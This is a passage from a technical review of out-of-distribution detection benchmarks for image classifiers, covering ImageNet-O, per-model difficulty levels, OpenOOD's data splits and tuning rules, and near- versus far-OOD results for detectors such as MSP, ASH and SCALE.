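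Next, they ran a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K over the remaining images and kept those that it assigned to one of its 1,000 classes with high confidence, which are images on which MSP fails. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then picked out clear images that didn't also belong to a training class. The students worked for several months on ImageNet-O and a companion set, ImageNet-A, which contains hard images of known classes.

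The final set has 2,000 images. One shows a T-Rex, which looks a lot like a triceratops, one of the training classes. For the ID images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, chosen to cover most of the broad categories. Each class has 50 validation images, for a total of 10,000. They measured AUPR with OOD images as the positives. Random guessing would score 16.7%, the share of test images that are OOD (2,000 of 12,000).

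In the first results, MSP did no better than guessing, with an AUPR of 16.2% on a ResNet-50 and 16.1% on a DenseNet-121, which had played no part in the filtering. Larger and newer networks did a little better. A ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, a heavily modified version of it 23.9%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, 24.8%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its score to 21.9%, although that dataset contains the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against training on ImageNet-21K, because the test would be trivial for a model trained to recognise the OOD classes.

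ImageNet-O is much smaller than SSB-hard and much more carefully checked. It is less useful for finding which new classes are hard, because its makers removed every easy image. If a classifier rejects 95% of the images of some animal, ImageNet-O may contain only the other 5%, and a low score on those doesn't mean that the detector usually fails on that animal.

### Is the test unfair to the model that built it?

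Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, argue that ImageNet-O is strongly biased. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on it, and every other model beat ResNet-50, many of them easily. This would be expected if the filter had selected images that are hard specifically for ResNet-50 as well as images that are hard for all models.

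The toy case used earlier for AUROC and FPR@95 shows how large such an effect can be. Take two equally good classifiers, A and B. Both give ID images scores with mean 2.5 and OOD images scores with mean 0, all normally distributed with variance 1, so both have an AUROC of 96%. Let ρ be the correlation between their scores on OOD images. Now build a test from OOD images to which A gives a score of exactly 2. A's AUROC drops to Φ(0.5), or 69%. B's scores on the same images have mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ², so its AUROC is

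Φ( (2.5 − 2ρ) / √(2 − ρ²) )

B also gets 69% if the two models make the same mistakes (ρ = 1), but still gets 96% if their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0). At ρ = 0.5, B gets 87%, which makes it look far better than A, though the two are equally good.

Real classifiers seem to lie somewhere in between. The DenseNet's result suggests that much of the difficulty carries over to other models, as Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise. ImageNet-O can therefore support the claim that many classifiers share weaknesses. I would not use it to show that a new network beats ResNet-50, and even a comparison between two other networks may favour the one less similar to ResNet-50.

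The filter could also put MSP at a disadvantage, because Hendrycks and colleagues used MSP scores for filtering. There is less evidence of this, since none of the three other detectors they tried, including max logit, did noticeably better than MSP.

### A separate difficulty ranking for every model

Galil and colleagues' solution is to give each classifier its own test. They start with ImageNet-21K and remove the ImageNet-1K classes, along with several kinds of doubtful class:

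- **More general or more specific versions of a training class:** "bear" goes, because "brown bear" is a training class.
- **Parts and wholes:** "pool table" goes, because its photographs usually contain the training class "pool ball".
- **Duplicates:** "hen" appears twice in ImageNet under different identifiers.
- **Small classes:** each class needs at least 200 images.

These rules matter for any test that uses the WordNet tree. "Bear" is only one step from "brown bear", so a ranking by distance alone would make it an excellent near-OOD class, even though it includes brown bears. Lookalike classes stay in the test set by default. For example, viceroy butterflies differ from monarchs, a training class, by a black line across the hindwing, and all 525 models classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

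For each OOD class y, Galil and colleagues set aside 150 images to estimate difficulty and 50 for the test itself. The severity of the class, for a model f with confidence score κ, is the model's average confidence on the 150 images:

s(y) = (1/150) Σ_x κ(x | f)

For each combination of model and score, they sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. Eleven evenly spaced windows, from the easiest to the hardest, become levels 0 to 10. With 11,000 classes, for example, there are 10,001 possible windows, and each level starts 1,000 classes after the last. The ID images are always ImageNet's validation set.

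At level 10, AUROC falls close to chance for every model, partly by design, since each model is tested on the thousand classes that are hardest for it. A single average would hide some differences between levels. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that this is because classes that look alike, such as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly", are also similar as text.

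They also report that most OOD classes appear at every level for at least one model, and conclude that difficulty is usually subjective. That supports their complaint about ImageNet-O, but the criterion is weak, because a class could be hard for almost all 525 models and still meet it.

### Can anyone compare models that took different tests?

The obvious reply is that a score of 60% on one set of classes and 55% on another doesn't show which model is better. Galil and colleagues answer with a short proof for level 10. Let Z be the hardest classes for model A and K the hardest for model B, and suppose that A does better on its own hardest classes:

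AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

Since Z is the hardest set for A, A must do at least as well on K:

AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

So A beats B on K, a set that both can take. A mirror-image argument works for the easiest classes at level 0.

The proof shows only that A beats B on B's worst classes, and B may win by more on A's worst classes. Suppose A scores 60% on Z and 70% on K, while B scores 80% on Z and 55% on K. A wins at level 10, by 60% to 55%, but B has the higher average over the two sets, 67.5% to 65%. The proof also doesn't cover levels 1 to 9, so it can't justify comparing models by their average over all levels.

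The second step also has a gap, because the method ranks classes by average confidence, which needn't match their ranking by AUROC. Suppose 85% of ID images score above 0.7. A class whose images all score 0.7 then has an AUROC of 85%. In another class, half of the images score almost 1 and half score 0.3. Its average confidence is lower, about 0.65, but its AUROC is only around 50%, because hardly any ID images score higher than the first half. The window with the highest average confidence may therefore not be the hardest one.

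The choice of level often has little effect on how models rank. The rankings of the 525 models at levels 4 and 5 have a correlation of 0.99. But the correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.38, so a model that rejects its easiest classes well may be mediocre on its hardest.

Per-model levels help researchers find where a particular classifier fails and whether a detector helps there. Comparing two classifiers to decide which is better still requires a common test, preferably one selected without using either classifier. SSB-hard meets that condition because its classes were chosen using only the WordNet tree.

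### Near and far plankton

In a specialised field, the intended use can settle which classes are near. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, divided a public collection of images from Daya Bay in Shenzhen, China, with 92 classes. Earlier plankton tests often took their OOD images from datasets with very different imaging conditions, which a detector could exploit. Here, the near group and one of the two far groups come from the same collection as the training images:

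- **ID:** 54 classes of common plankton that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish, which can clog the cooling systems of nuclear power plants.
- **Near-OOD:** 26 classes of related organisms, including some larval stages and small crustaceans called ostracods.
- **Far-OOD, same collection:** 12 classes of clutter, such as bubbles, particles and body fragments.
- **Far-OOD, other collections:** seven standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN and Textures.

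The near group contains classes that resemble the ID classes in form or ecology but are rarer or less important to monitor. This grouping suits monitoring stations, which will keep encountering organisms they don't need to count. It makes the benchmark less useful for studying how biological relatedness affects detection, because a class's group also depends on its rarity and importance. The clutter group is valuable because it tests detectors on plainly irrelevant images from the same camera.

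Han and colleagues ran 22 post-hoc detectors under OpenOOD's rules. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, scored best overall and did especially well on the far groups. They report each detector's best result across nine network architectures. A monitoring station would have to choose an architecture before seeing the unknown organisms, so its scores would probably be somewhat lower.

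## The OpenOOD suite: data splits, rules and leaderboards

By 2022, researchers had many OOD test sets to choose from, and papers tended to use different ones. Zhang and colleagues charted the dataset pairs in more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Some papers still used the shrunken image sets with resizing artifacts. Yang and colleagues add that some papers report only the datasets on which their method does well, and that papers using the same datasets often prepare the images differently. As a result, readers usually couldn't tell which of two detectors was better.

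OpenOOD standardizes the datasets, image preprocessing and classifiers, and provides code that runs every detector on them. It also restricts which images researchers may use for tuning, because many published scores came from detectors tuned on the test data.

### Tuning on the test images

Most detectors have at least one setting to choose, such as the share of activations that ASH deletes. The ODIN paper tuned its settings separately for each OOD test set, and the original Mahalanobis paper did the same with its layer weights. Zhang and colleagues give OpenGAN as another example. It trains a small network to separate real features from generated ones. When they chose its settings on separate validation images, its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset was 54% on near-OOD images and 55% on far-OOD images, barely better than guessing.

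Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this kind of tuning inflates a score. For each OOD dataset t, they compare two AUROCs:

w(t) = AUROC on t after fitting the detector on other images from t

h(t) = AUROC on t after fitting it only on other OOD datasets

Both cases use the same ID and test images, so w(t) − h(t) measures how much the detector gained from exposure to that particular dataset. The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

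| What the fit could adjust | ImageNet, w | ImageNet, h | CIFAR-100, w | CIFAR-100, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| 13 weights | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| One weight per feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

The fitted detector in the last row appears almost 14 points better on CIFAR-100, but on a dataset it hasn't seen, it is six points worse than a detector that needs no fitting. Testing on new images from the dataset used for fitting doesn't reveal the problem, because the detector has learned what that dataset looks like.

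When Lee and Kang instead chose the single constant using the OOD images that OpenOOD sets aside for validation, the inflation disappeared on both benchmarks. OpenOOD's tuning rule therefore seems safe for a detector with one setting, but their results don't show that it is safe for detectors that fit many weights to OOD data.

### From version 1 to version 1.5

Version 1 came out in 2022 with nine benchmarks from three fields. One was an anomaly-detection test, in which a model trained on flawless industrial products has to spot damaged ones. Four were open-set recognition tests that split the classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet into known and unknown. The other four were OOD tests with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as the ID datasets. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare methods across the fields because a method from one often works in another. They ran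 35 methods, but only once each because they lacked computing power.

Version 1.5 followed in 2023, with a journal paper in 2024. It concentrates on OOD detection and drops MNIST from its main benchmarks. It adds ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that is cheaper to experiment on, and covers 40 methods. Except on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and report the average. These are the four standard benchmarks:

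| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD validation images | Outlier-training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
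| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O | None |

OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes. NINCO is a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand for training-class objects, and OpenImage-O comes from Open Images, a large public photo collection. Two more benchmarks, for full-spectrum detection, use the same OOD images but add corrupted or restyled images of the training classes to the ID images.

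OpenOOD also sets aside ID images for validation. For each CIFAR dataset, it uses 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for validation and the other 9,000 for testing. For ImageNet-1K, it uses 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images for validation and the other 45,000 for testing. It doesn't change the ImageNet training set, so anyone can test existing classifiers without retraining them.

### Why outlier classes must not overlap

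Some methods train on outliers, images the developer knows to be OOD. Outlier exposure, for example, teaches a classifier to assign equal probability to all its classes when it sees one. If the test uses the same outlier classes, the classifier only has to recognise them again. This is ordinary supervised classification with an extra "reject" class, whereas a deployed system has no list of the unknown classes it will meet.

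As a made-up example of how far an overlap could distort a score, suppose a detector has an AUROC of 80% on new classes and 99% on classes it saw as outliers in training. If the near-OOD group consists of one dataset of each kind, the group's average is 89.5%, although the detector's AUROC on new classes is still 80%.

Version 1 had this flaw in its CIFAR benchmarks, where the outlier-training data was the whole Tiny ImageNet training set and Tiny ImageNet was also one of the near-OOD test sets. Even so, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, outlier exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of only 76%, compared with 87% for MSP. A likely reason is that the Tiny ImageNet training set also contains CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs, so the method trained the classifier to give low confidence to images that it should have accepted. UDG, which is designed to find ID images hidden among the outliers, reached 92%.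 The version 1 figures for these methods therefore contain two errors, one raising the scores and one lowering them, and the averages don't show how large each one is.

In version 1.5, the OOD test classes can't appear in the outlier training data or the validation data. To build the outlier set TIN-597, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that Tiny ImageNet doesn't use and removed 203 that are related to CIFAR classes in WordNet. The outliers for ImageNet-200 come from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. Version 1.5 has no outlier set for ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find images whose classes don't overlap with the test sets.

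With the new data, outlier exposure reached 95% on the CIFAR-10 near group. On CIFAR-100, it beat MSP by eight points on the near group and by less than four on the far group. Zhang and colleagues attribute its near-OOD lead to the resemblance between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, which both consist of ImageNet photographs. The outliers are therefore not independent of the test data, even though the two share no classes.

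The validation images have a similar weakness. On CIFAR they come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies a near-OOD test set, but on ImageNet they come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a far-OOD test set. A researcher who tunes a detector on ImageNet therefore chooses the setting that works best on far-OOD images, which are easier to detect. Another setting might give a better near-OOD score, but the rules provide no near-OOD validation images for finding it.

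### From a pretrained ResNet-50 to a leaderboard row

Testing MSP on ImageNet-1K takes about ten lines of Python and goes like this:

1. **Load the classifier.** The standard choice is the ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of vision models. The user also loads the image preparation that belongs to its weights. OpenOOD's script can load more than one version of the weights, so a paper has to name the version it used.
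2. **Create the evaluator.** The user passes in the classifier and names the ID dataset and the detector. The evaluator then downloads the test images.
3. **Prepare the detector.** MSP needs no preparation, but KNN and the Mahalanobis detector first have to compute the features of training images. For a detector with settings, the evaluator can try a list of values and keep the one with the best AUROC on 5,000 ID and 1,763 OOD validation images. This search is off by default, as the OpenOOD README explains.
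4. **Score the images.** The evaluator computes a score for each of the 45,000 ID test images and for every OOD image. It then calculates AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 for each OOD dataset separately.
5. **Average within each group.** The near-OOD AUROC is the mean of the figures for SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD AUROC is the mean of the other three.

For MSP, the result is 76.0% near and 85.2% far, next to a classification accuracy of 76.2%.

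Step 5 gives each dataset the same weight, so a NINCO image counts for about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image. This can move the result by a few points. On ImageNet-200, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists an AUROC for MSP of 80.4% on SSB-hard and 86.3% on NINCO, which average 83.3%. Pooling all the images would give 81.0%. Equal weights are reasonable because SSB-hard would otherwise almost entirely determine the near-OOD score, but the average doesn't measure performance on an image drawn at random from the near-OOD group.

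To get a row on the leaderboard, a method's developers open a GitHub issue and submit their results. In *CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard*, an issue from May 2024, rmagesh148 (2024) asked for a row for the CombOOD detector. A maintainer noticed that the results included MNIST as an OOD dataset for ImageNet, which only version 1 did. He asked the developers to rerun everything on version 1.5, including the CIFAR benchmarks, which had changed less. The maintainers had asked for result files and made contributing code optional, so a row can come from the developers' own run, even though the test images and metrics are standard.

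A leaderboard row also describes a detector paired with a particular classifier. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested a version of ASH that averages an AUROC of 89.7% with ResNet-50. With ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network whose features can be negative, the same detector averages 26.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

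### Near by content on CIFAR, near by difficulty on ImageNet

The CIFAR benchmarks divide OOD datasets into near and far by what their images show. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet all contain photographs of individual objects, so each counts as near-OOD for the others. Datasets of digits, textures and scenes count as far-OOD. Under this definition, near-OOD images aren't necessarily harder to detect than far-OOD images, and they weren't harder for MSP on CIFAR-100.

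On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues looked at how well detectors performed on each dataset and put the hard datasets in the near group. They then cite the wide AUROC gap between the groups as confirmation that the near group is harder for every detector. This is circular, because sorting datasets by difficulty produces a gap no matter what the images show.

How large a difference would sorting produce on its own? Suppose that the AUROCs on five datasets are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. On average, the five values in order lie at −1.16s, −0.50s, 0, 0.50s and 1.16s from the mean. If the lowest two become the near group, then

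expected gap = (0 + 0.50s + 1.16s)/3 − (−1.16s − 0.50s)/2 ≈ 1.4s

The actual AUROCs of MSP on ImageNet-200, again from *Mining the Shadows*, are:

| Dataset | Group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 80.4 |
| NINCO | near | 86.3 |
| Textures | far | 88.4 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 89.2 |
| iNaturalist | far | 92.8 |

The five datasets' MSP scores have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Sorting five random values with this spread into a low group and a high group would give an expected gap of about 6.3 points, close to the actual gap of 6.8. The datasets differ in difficulty for MSP, and chance can't explain much of that difference because each has thousands of images. But the gap between the groups is no evidence that images are hard because they resemble the training classes.

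The boundary between near and far isn't sharp either. NINCO is only two points below Textures but six above SSB-hard. Some detectors even do worse on some far datasets than on near ones. For Gram, which checks for unusual correlations between features, the hardest of the five datasets is iNaturalist, a far dataset, with an AUROC of 65.3%. On ImageNet-200, RankFeat, which simplifies the feature matrix before scoring, has an AUROC of 57% on the near group and 38% on the far group.

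The order can also change with the classifier. For ConvNeXt-B in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), MSP has an AUROC of 75.5% on SSB-hard, 81.1% on NINCO and 74.4% on Textures, so a "far" dataset is the hardest of the three. With the energy score, the far group as a whole is harder than the near group, with an AUROC of 52.6% against 64.8%. For classifiers like the ResNets in OpenOOD's main results, a low near-OOD score on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the benchmark was built, but other classifiers won't necessarily have one.

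The circularity affects only the group labels. Unlike ImageNet-O, OpenOOD didn't use a detector to pick the images, and the classes in SSB-hard come from the WordNet tree. A low score on SSB-hard alone is therefore better evidence of how a detector handles related classes than the near-OOD average. However, SSB-hard is known to contain some objects from the training classes, and a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. Such errors can have a large effect. When Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular OOD datasets with cleaned samples of them, FPR@95 was lower on every cleaned sample, and the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

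The groups also changed between versions, so a near-OOD score for ImageNet is hard to interpret without the version number. In version 1, the near group for ImageNet consisted of iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a sample of the Species dataset. Version 1.5 moves the first two to the far group and drops the others. With a ResNet-50, KNN's near-OOD AUROC fell from 80.8% in version 1 to 71.1% in version 1.5, while MSP's rose from 69.3% to 76.0%, putting MSP ahead. ImageNet-O was built from MSP's mistakes, which probably lowered MSP's score in version 1.

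Papers sometimes conflate the two meanings of "near". For instance, Guglielmo and Masana write that OpenOOD's near and far groups indicate semantic distance from the ID dataset, which is true of the CIFAR groups but not the ImageNet ones.

### PyTorch-OOD

The closest alternative is PyTorch-OOD, a Python library from 2022 that also implements detectors and loads test sets. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in May 2023, when PyTorch-OOD had 19 methods and OpenOOD had 40. They criticise PyTorch-OOD for keeping the image sets with resizing artifacts and for using ImageNet-O, which version 1 of OpenOOD also used.

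They also object that PyTorch-OOD counts corrupted and restyled images of trained classes as OOD. This is a disagreement about what a detector should reject, and someone who wants a system to reject blurred photographs could reasonably prefer PyTorch-OOD's definition. A detector that does well under one definition may do badly under the other. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool and is more than three years old, so it is not a reliable description of what PyTorch-OOD offers now.

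### The leaderboard, the code and version 2 in 2026

OpenOOD's web page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has a leaderboard for each of the four standard and two full-spectrum benchmarks. In January 2026, the page's only news item was still the June 2023 launch.

In June 2026, the latest release in the repository of Yang and colleagues was still version 1.5, but the list of methods had grown to more than 60. Outside developers also contributed after the release. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / jingkang50 / openood issue stats* lists 21 proposed code changes from nine people in the year to February 2025.

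In their 2024 journal paper, Zhang and colleagues promised a version 2 that would go beyond image classification to object detection, image segmentation and text. Three years after version 1.5, version 2 had not been released. The README's source still contains a call for contributors to version 2, with plans for vision–language and large language models, but it is commented out and hidden from visitors to the page.

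Researchers have kept using the 2023 splits anyway. Guglielmo and Masana tested their detector on all four standard benchmarks in April 2026. In July, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (*Representation Trajectories Matters*, 2026) ran 38 classifiers on those four and on the old MNIST benchmark, but left the MNIST results out of their main comparison because the scores were too close to perfect. Lee and Kang used the splits in October, with three differences in their CIFAR data. In November, *Mining the Shadows* and *Don't Replace, Complement* reported results on the same five ImageNet OOD sets.

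Some of this newer work does no tuning on OOD data. Guglielmo and Masana's detector has no settings to tune. De la Jara and colleagues' detector has one weight, which they fixed in advance and used for every classifier and benchmark.

Fixed splits also let researchers reuse old results. *Mining the Shadows* very probably copied its baseline scores from the version 1.5 paper, since the averages and the variation between training runs match to the second decimal place. Reusing scores saves a lot of computing and is fair as long as the new detector runs on the same classifiers and images. However, any mistake in the 2023 results can reappear in papers published years later.

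## Near-OOD and far-OOD results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark runs every post-hoc detector on the same ResNet-50, so differences in their scores come from the detectors. The table shows the AUROCs, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues measured for five detectors. The last two columns compare each detector's shortfall from a perfect 100 with MSP's. On the far-OOD group, for example, MSP falls 14.77 points short and ASH falls 4.26 short, so ASH removes 71% of MSP's shortfall.

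| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Near shortfall removed | Far shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | – | – |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 6% | 57% |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 9% | 71% |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | −16% | 50% |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 | −21% | 34% |

The gap between a method's AUROC and 100% is the chance that it scores a random OOD image as more in-distribution than a random ID image. For ASH, that chance is about 4% on far-OOD and 22% on near-OOD, only slightly below MSP's 24% on near-OOD. ViM and KNN do better than MSP on far-OOD but worse on near-OOD.

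Including these four, Zhang and colleagues report ImageNet-1K scores for 18 post-hoc detectors besides MSP. Fourteen beat MSP on the far group, but only six beat it on the near group. One of the six is temperature scaling, which just divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Its near-OOD score of 77.14% is the third highest, and its gain over MSP is about half of ASH's.

The contrast is sharper on ImageNet-200, where the classifier is a ResNet-18. Temperature scaling is the only post-hoc detector that beats MSP on near-OOD images, by 83.69% to 83.34%. ASH has the best far-OOD score of the post-hoc detectors, 93.90%, but scores a point lower than MSP on near-OOD images.

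Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection is harder and that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors on far-OOD data. The second explanation is plausible, since iNaturalist and Textures were already standard tests for ImageNet detectors before OpenOOD adopted them. Sorting the ImageNet datasets by difficulty may also have exaggerated the difference. If the newer detectors' results influenced the sorting, the datasets on which those detectors had improved least would tend to be placed in the near group.

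### When near-OOD images are easier

MSP scores higher on CIFAR-100's near group (80.27%) than on its far group (77.76%). The difference is unlikely to be chance, since the standard deviations over three training runs are only 0.11 and 0.44 points. Temperature scaling, ODIN and the energy score also do better on the near group. ViM does better on the far group (81.70% against 74.98%), and so does RMDS, a Mahalanobis variant that compares an image's distance from each class with its distance from the training data as a whole.

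The plankton benchmark has a similar reversal. MSP's best AUROC is 94.41% on unfamiliar plankton but 87.58% on the seven unrelated datasets. For the Mahalanobis detector, the figures are 93.40% and 99.98%. The best network may differ between tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Han and colleagues attribute MSP's weakness to overconfidence on images far from the training data, a distance the Mahalanobis detector measures directly.

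### No detector wins everywhere

ASH, the best of OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, does badly on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC is 75.27% on near-OOD data and 78.49% on far-OOD data, about 12 points below MSP on each. KNN has the best near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, at 90.64%, but scores almost five points below MSP on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD group.

Methods that change the classifier's training can also rank well on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits constant during training, and RotPred trains the network to predict an image's rotation as well. On CIFAR-10's near group they score 92.33% and 92.68%, ahead of every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1K they score 74.62% and 76.52%, lower than an ordinary classifier with ASH.

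Zhang and colleagues think these methods may need larger models or longer training at ImageNet's scale. The test may also have been slightly unfair to them. When a method had no official ImageNet model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the standard ResNet-50 for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of training a new network. A method designed to shape a network from the start may have less effect on one that is already trained.

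### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure, the method that teaches a classifier to be uncertain on known OOD images, gives some of the largest near-OOD gains in OpenOOD. The gains vary a lot between benchmarks:

| ID dataset | MSP, near | Outlier exposure, near | MSP, far | Outlier exposure, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
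| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data mainly helps when it resembles the test data, as TIN-597 resembles Tiny ImageNet. On the far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, outlier exposure is no better than ViM or KNN, which need no outlier data.

The near-OOD average gives equal weight to Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so it may also hide an uneven gain. An eight-point improvement could mean 16 points on Tiny ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. A developer who can't predict which new objects will turn up should expect a gain closer to the one on the less similar dataset.

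Outlier exposure may gain little even when its outliers and the test data share a source. On ImageNet-200, the outliers and SSB-hard both come from the ImageNet collection, yet outlier exposure adds only 1.5 points on near-OOD and loses 1.1 on far-OOD. UDG, another outlier method, lowers the near-OOD score to 74.30% and classification accuracy from 86% to 68%.

### Data augmentation helps where new detectors didn't

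Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of its training images. Zhang and colleagues combined six augmentation methods with existing detectors on ImageNet-1K. Some methods change colours or shapes, while StyleAugment changes a photograph's visual style. AugMix blends several altered copies of one photograph and keeps its label.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP, near | ASH, near | ASH, far |
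|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.18 | 76.02 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78 | 78.21 | 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 | 79.81 | 95.01 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 | 82.16 | 96.05 |
| DeepAugment | 76.77 | 76.67 | 79.14 | 93.90 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 | 78.92 | 92.17 |
| RegMixup | 76.68 | 77.04 | 78.45 | 95.35 |

With ASH as the detector, all six raise the near-OOD score, though StyleAugment's gain is negligible, and five lower the far-OOD score. Changing the detector had mostly lowered near-OOD scores and raised far-OOD scores. AugMix raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC by four points, almost twice the gain from replacing MSP with ASH.

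Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that varied training images discourage a network from relying on spurious features, such as fine patterns that happen to appear with a class. The network is then less likely to make a confident prediction on an OOD image that has the pattern but not the object.

The results on ImageNet-200 make this less convincing. AugMix is the only one of the six that improves ASH's near-OOD score there, by half a point, and RegMixup lowers it by three points. In the ImageNet-1K comparison, the AugMix network trained for 180 epochs and the standard one for 90, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

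### SCALE and ISH

Later in 2023, a change to ASH brought a further improvement on the same ResNet-50. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, worked out which part of ASH was responsible for its success. ASH first deletes all activations below a chosen percentile. One variant, ASH-S, then multiplies the rest by exp(r), where

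r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the percentile)

Xu and colleagues found that deleting activations hurts detection and multiplying them helps. Their detector, SCALE, therefore keeps every activation, multiplies them all by exp(r) and computes the energy score. Here r is the sum of an image's activations divided by the sum of those above a chosen percentile. Suppose that percentile is the 85th, and the top 15% of activations make up half of an ID image's total and 60% of an OOD image's total. Then r is 2 for the ID image and 1.67 for the OOD image, so SCALE multiplies their features by 7.4 and 5.3 respectively, which pushes their energy scores apart.

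The paper also applies the same idea to training, in a method called ISH. It fine-tunes the ResNet-50 for ten more epochs and gives images with a large r more influence on the last layer's weights, on the assumption that these images are the most typical of the training data.

| Training | Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ASH-S | 79.63 | 96.47 | 75.51 |
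| Standard | SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 | 76.18 |
| Ten more ordinary epochs | SCALE | 82.67 | 96.24 | 76.84 |
| AugMix | SCALE | 83.55 | 95.99 | 77.64 |
| ISH | SCALE | 84.01 | 96.79 | 76.74 |

ASH-S scores higher here than ASH does in OpenOOD, very probably because the two papers used different variants. OpenOOD's ASH averages 88.7% over the five OOD datasets, which matches the 88.75% that Guglielmo and Masana report for ASH-B, a version that sets all remaining activations to the same value. Comparing SCALE with OpenOOD's ASH row would therefore make SCALE's improvement look almost twice as large as it is.

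ISH raises SCALE's near-OOD score by 2.65 points, but the ten ordinary epochs in the third row add 1.31, so about half of the gain comes from extra training alone. ISH's half-point lead over AugMix is too small to settle which is better, because each method has only one ImageNet-1K network and scores may vary by a similar amount between training runs. On ImageNet-200, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points for ASH and 1 point for ReAct.

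Progress on near-OOD images had picked up. From OpenOOD's ASH to ISH with SCALE, the shortfall fell by 27% on near-OOD images and 25% on far-OOD images. SCALE still makes many more errors on near-OOD images, with an FPR@95 on the standard network of 59.8%, compared with 16.5% on far-OOD images. The corresponding figures for MSP are 65.7% and 51.5%.

SCALE's near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet both improve up to the 85th percentile and get worse beyond it. Tuning the percentile on OpenOOD's validation images therefore didn't favour either group, even though those images resemble the far-OOD data.

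### Newer detectors on the same classifier

In their April 2026 comparison of detectors that edit activations, Guglielmo and Masana still found SCALE best on the standard ResNet-50. It averaged 90.42% over the five OOD datasets, against 86.55% for their own detector, RAS. RAS replaces an image's largest activation with the average largest activation in the training set, the second-largest with the average second-largest, and so on, so that only the order of the activations differs between images.

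Compared with the plain energy score, RAS gains 3.45 points on NINCO but loses 0.80 on SSB-hard, which contains closely related classes. Its average near-OOD gain of about 1.3 points therefore comes entirely from NINCO. On the far-OOD datasets, RAS gains between three and five points.

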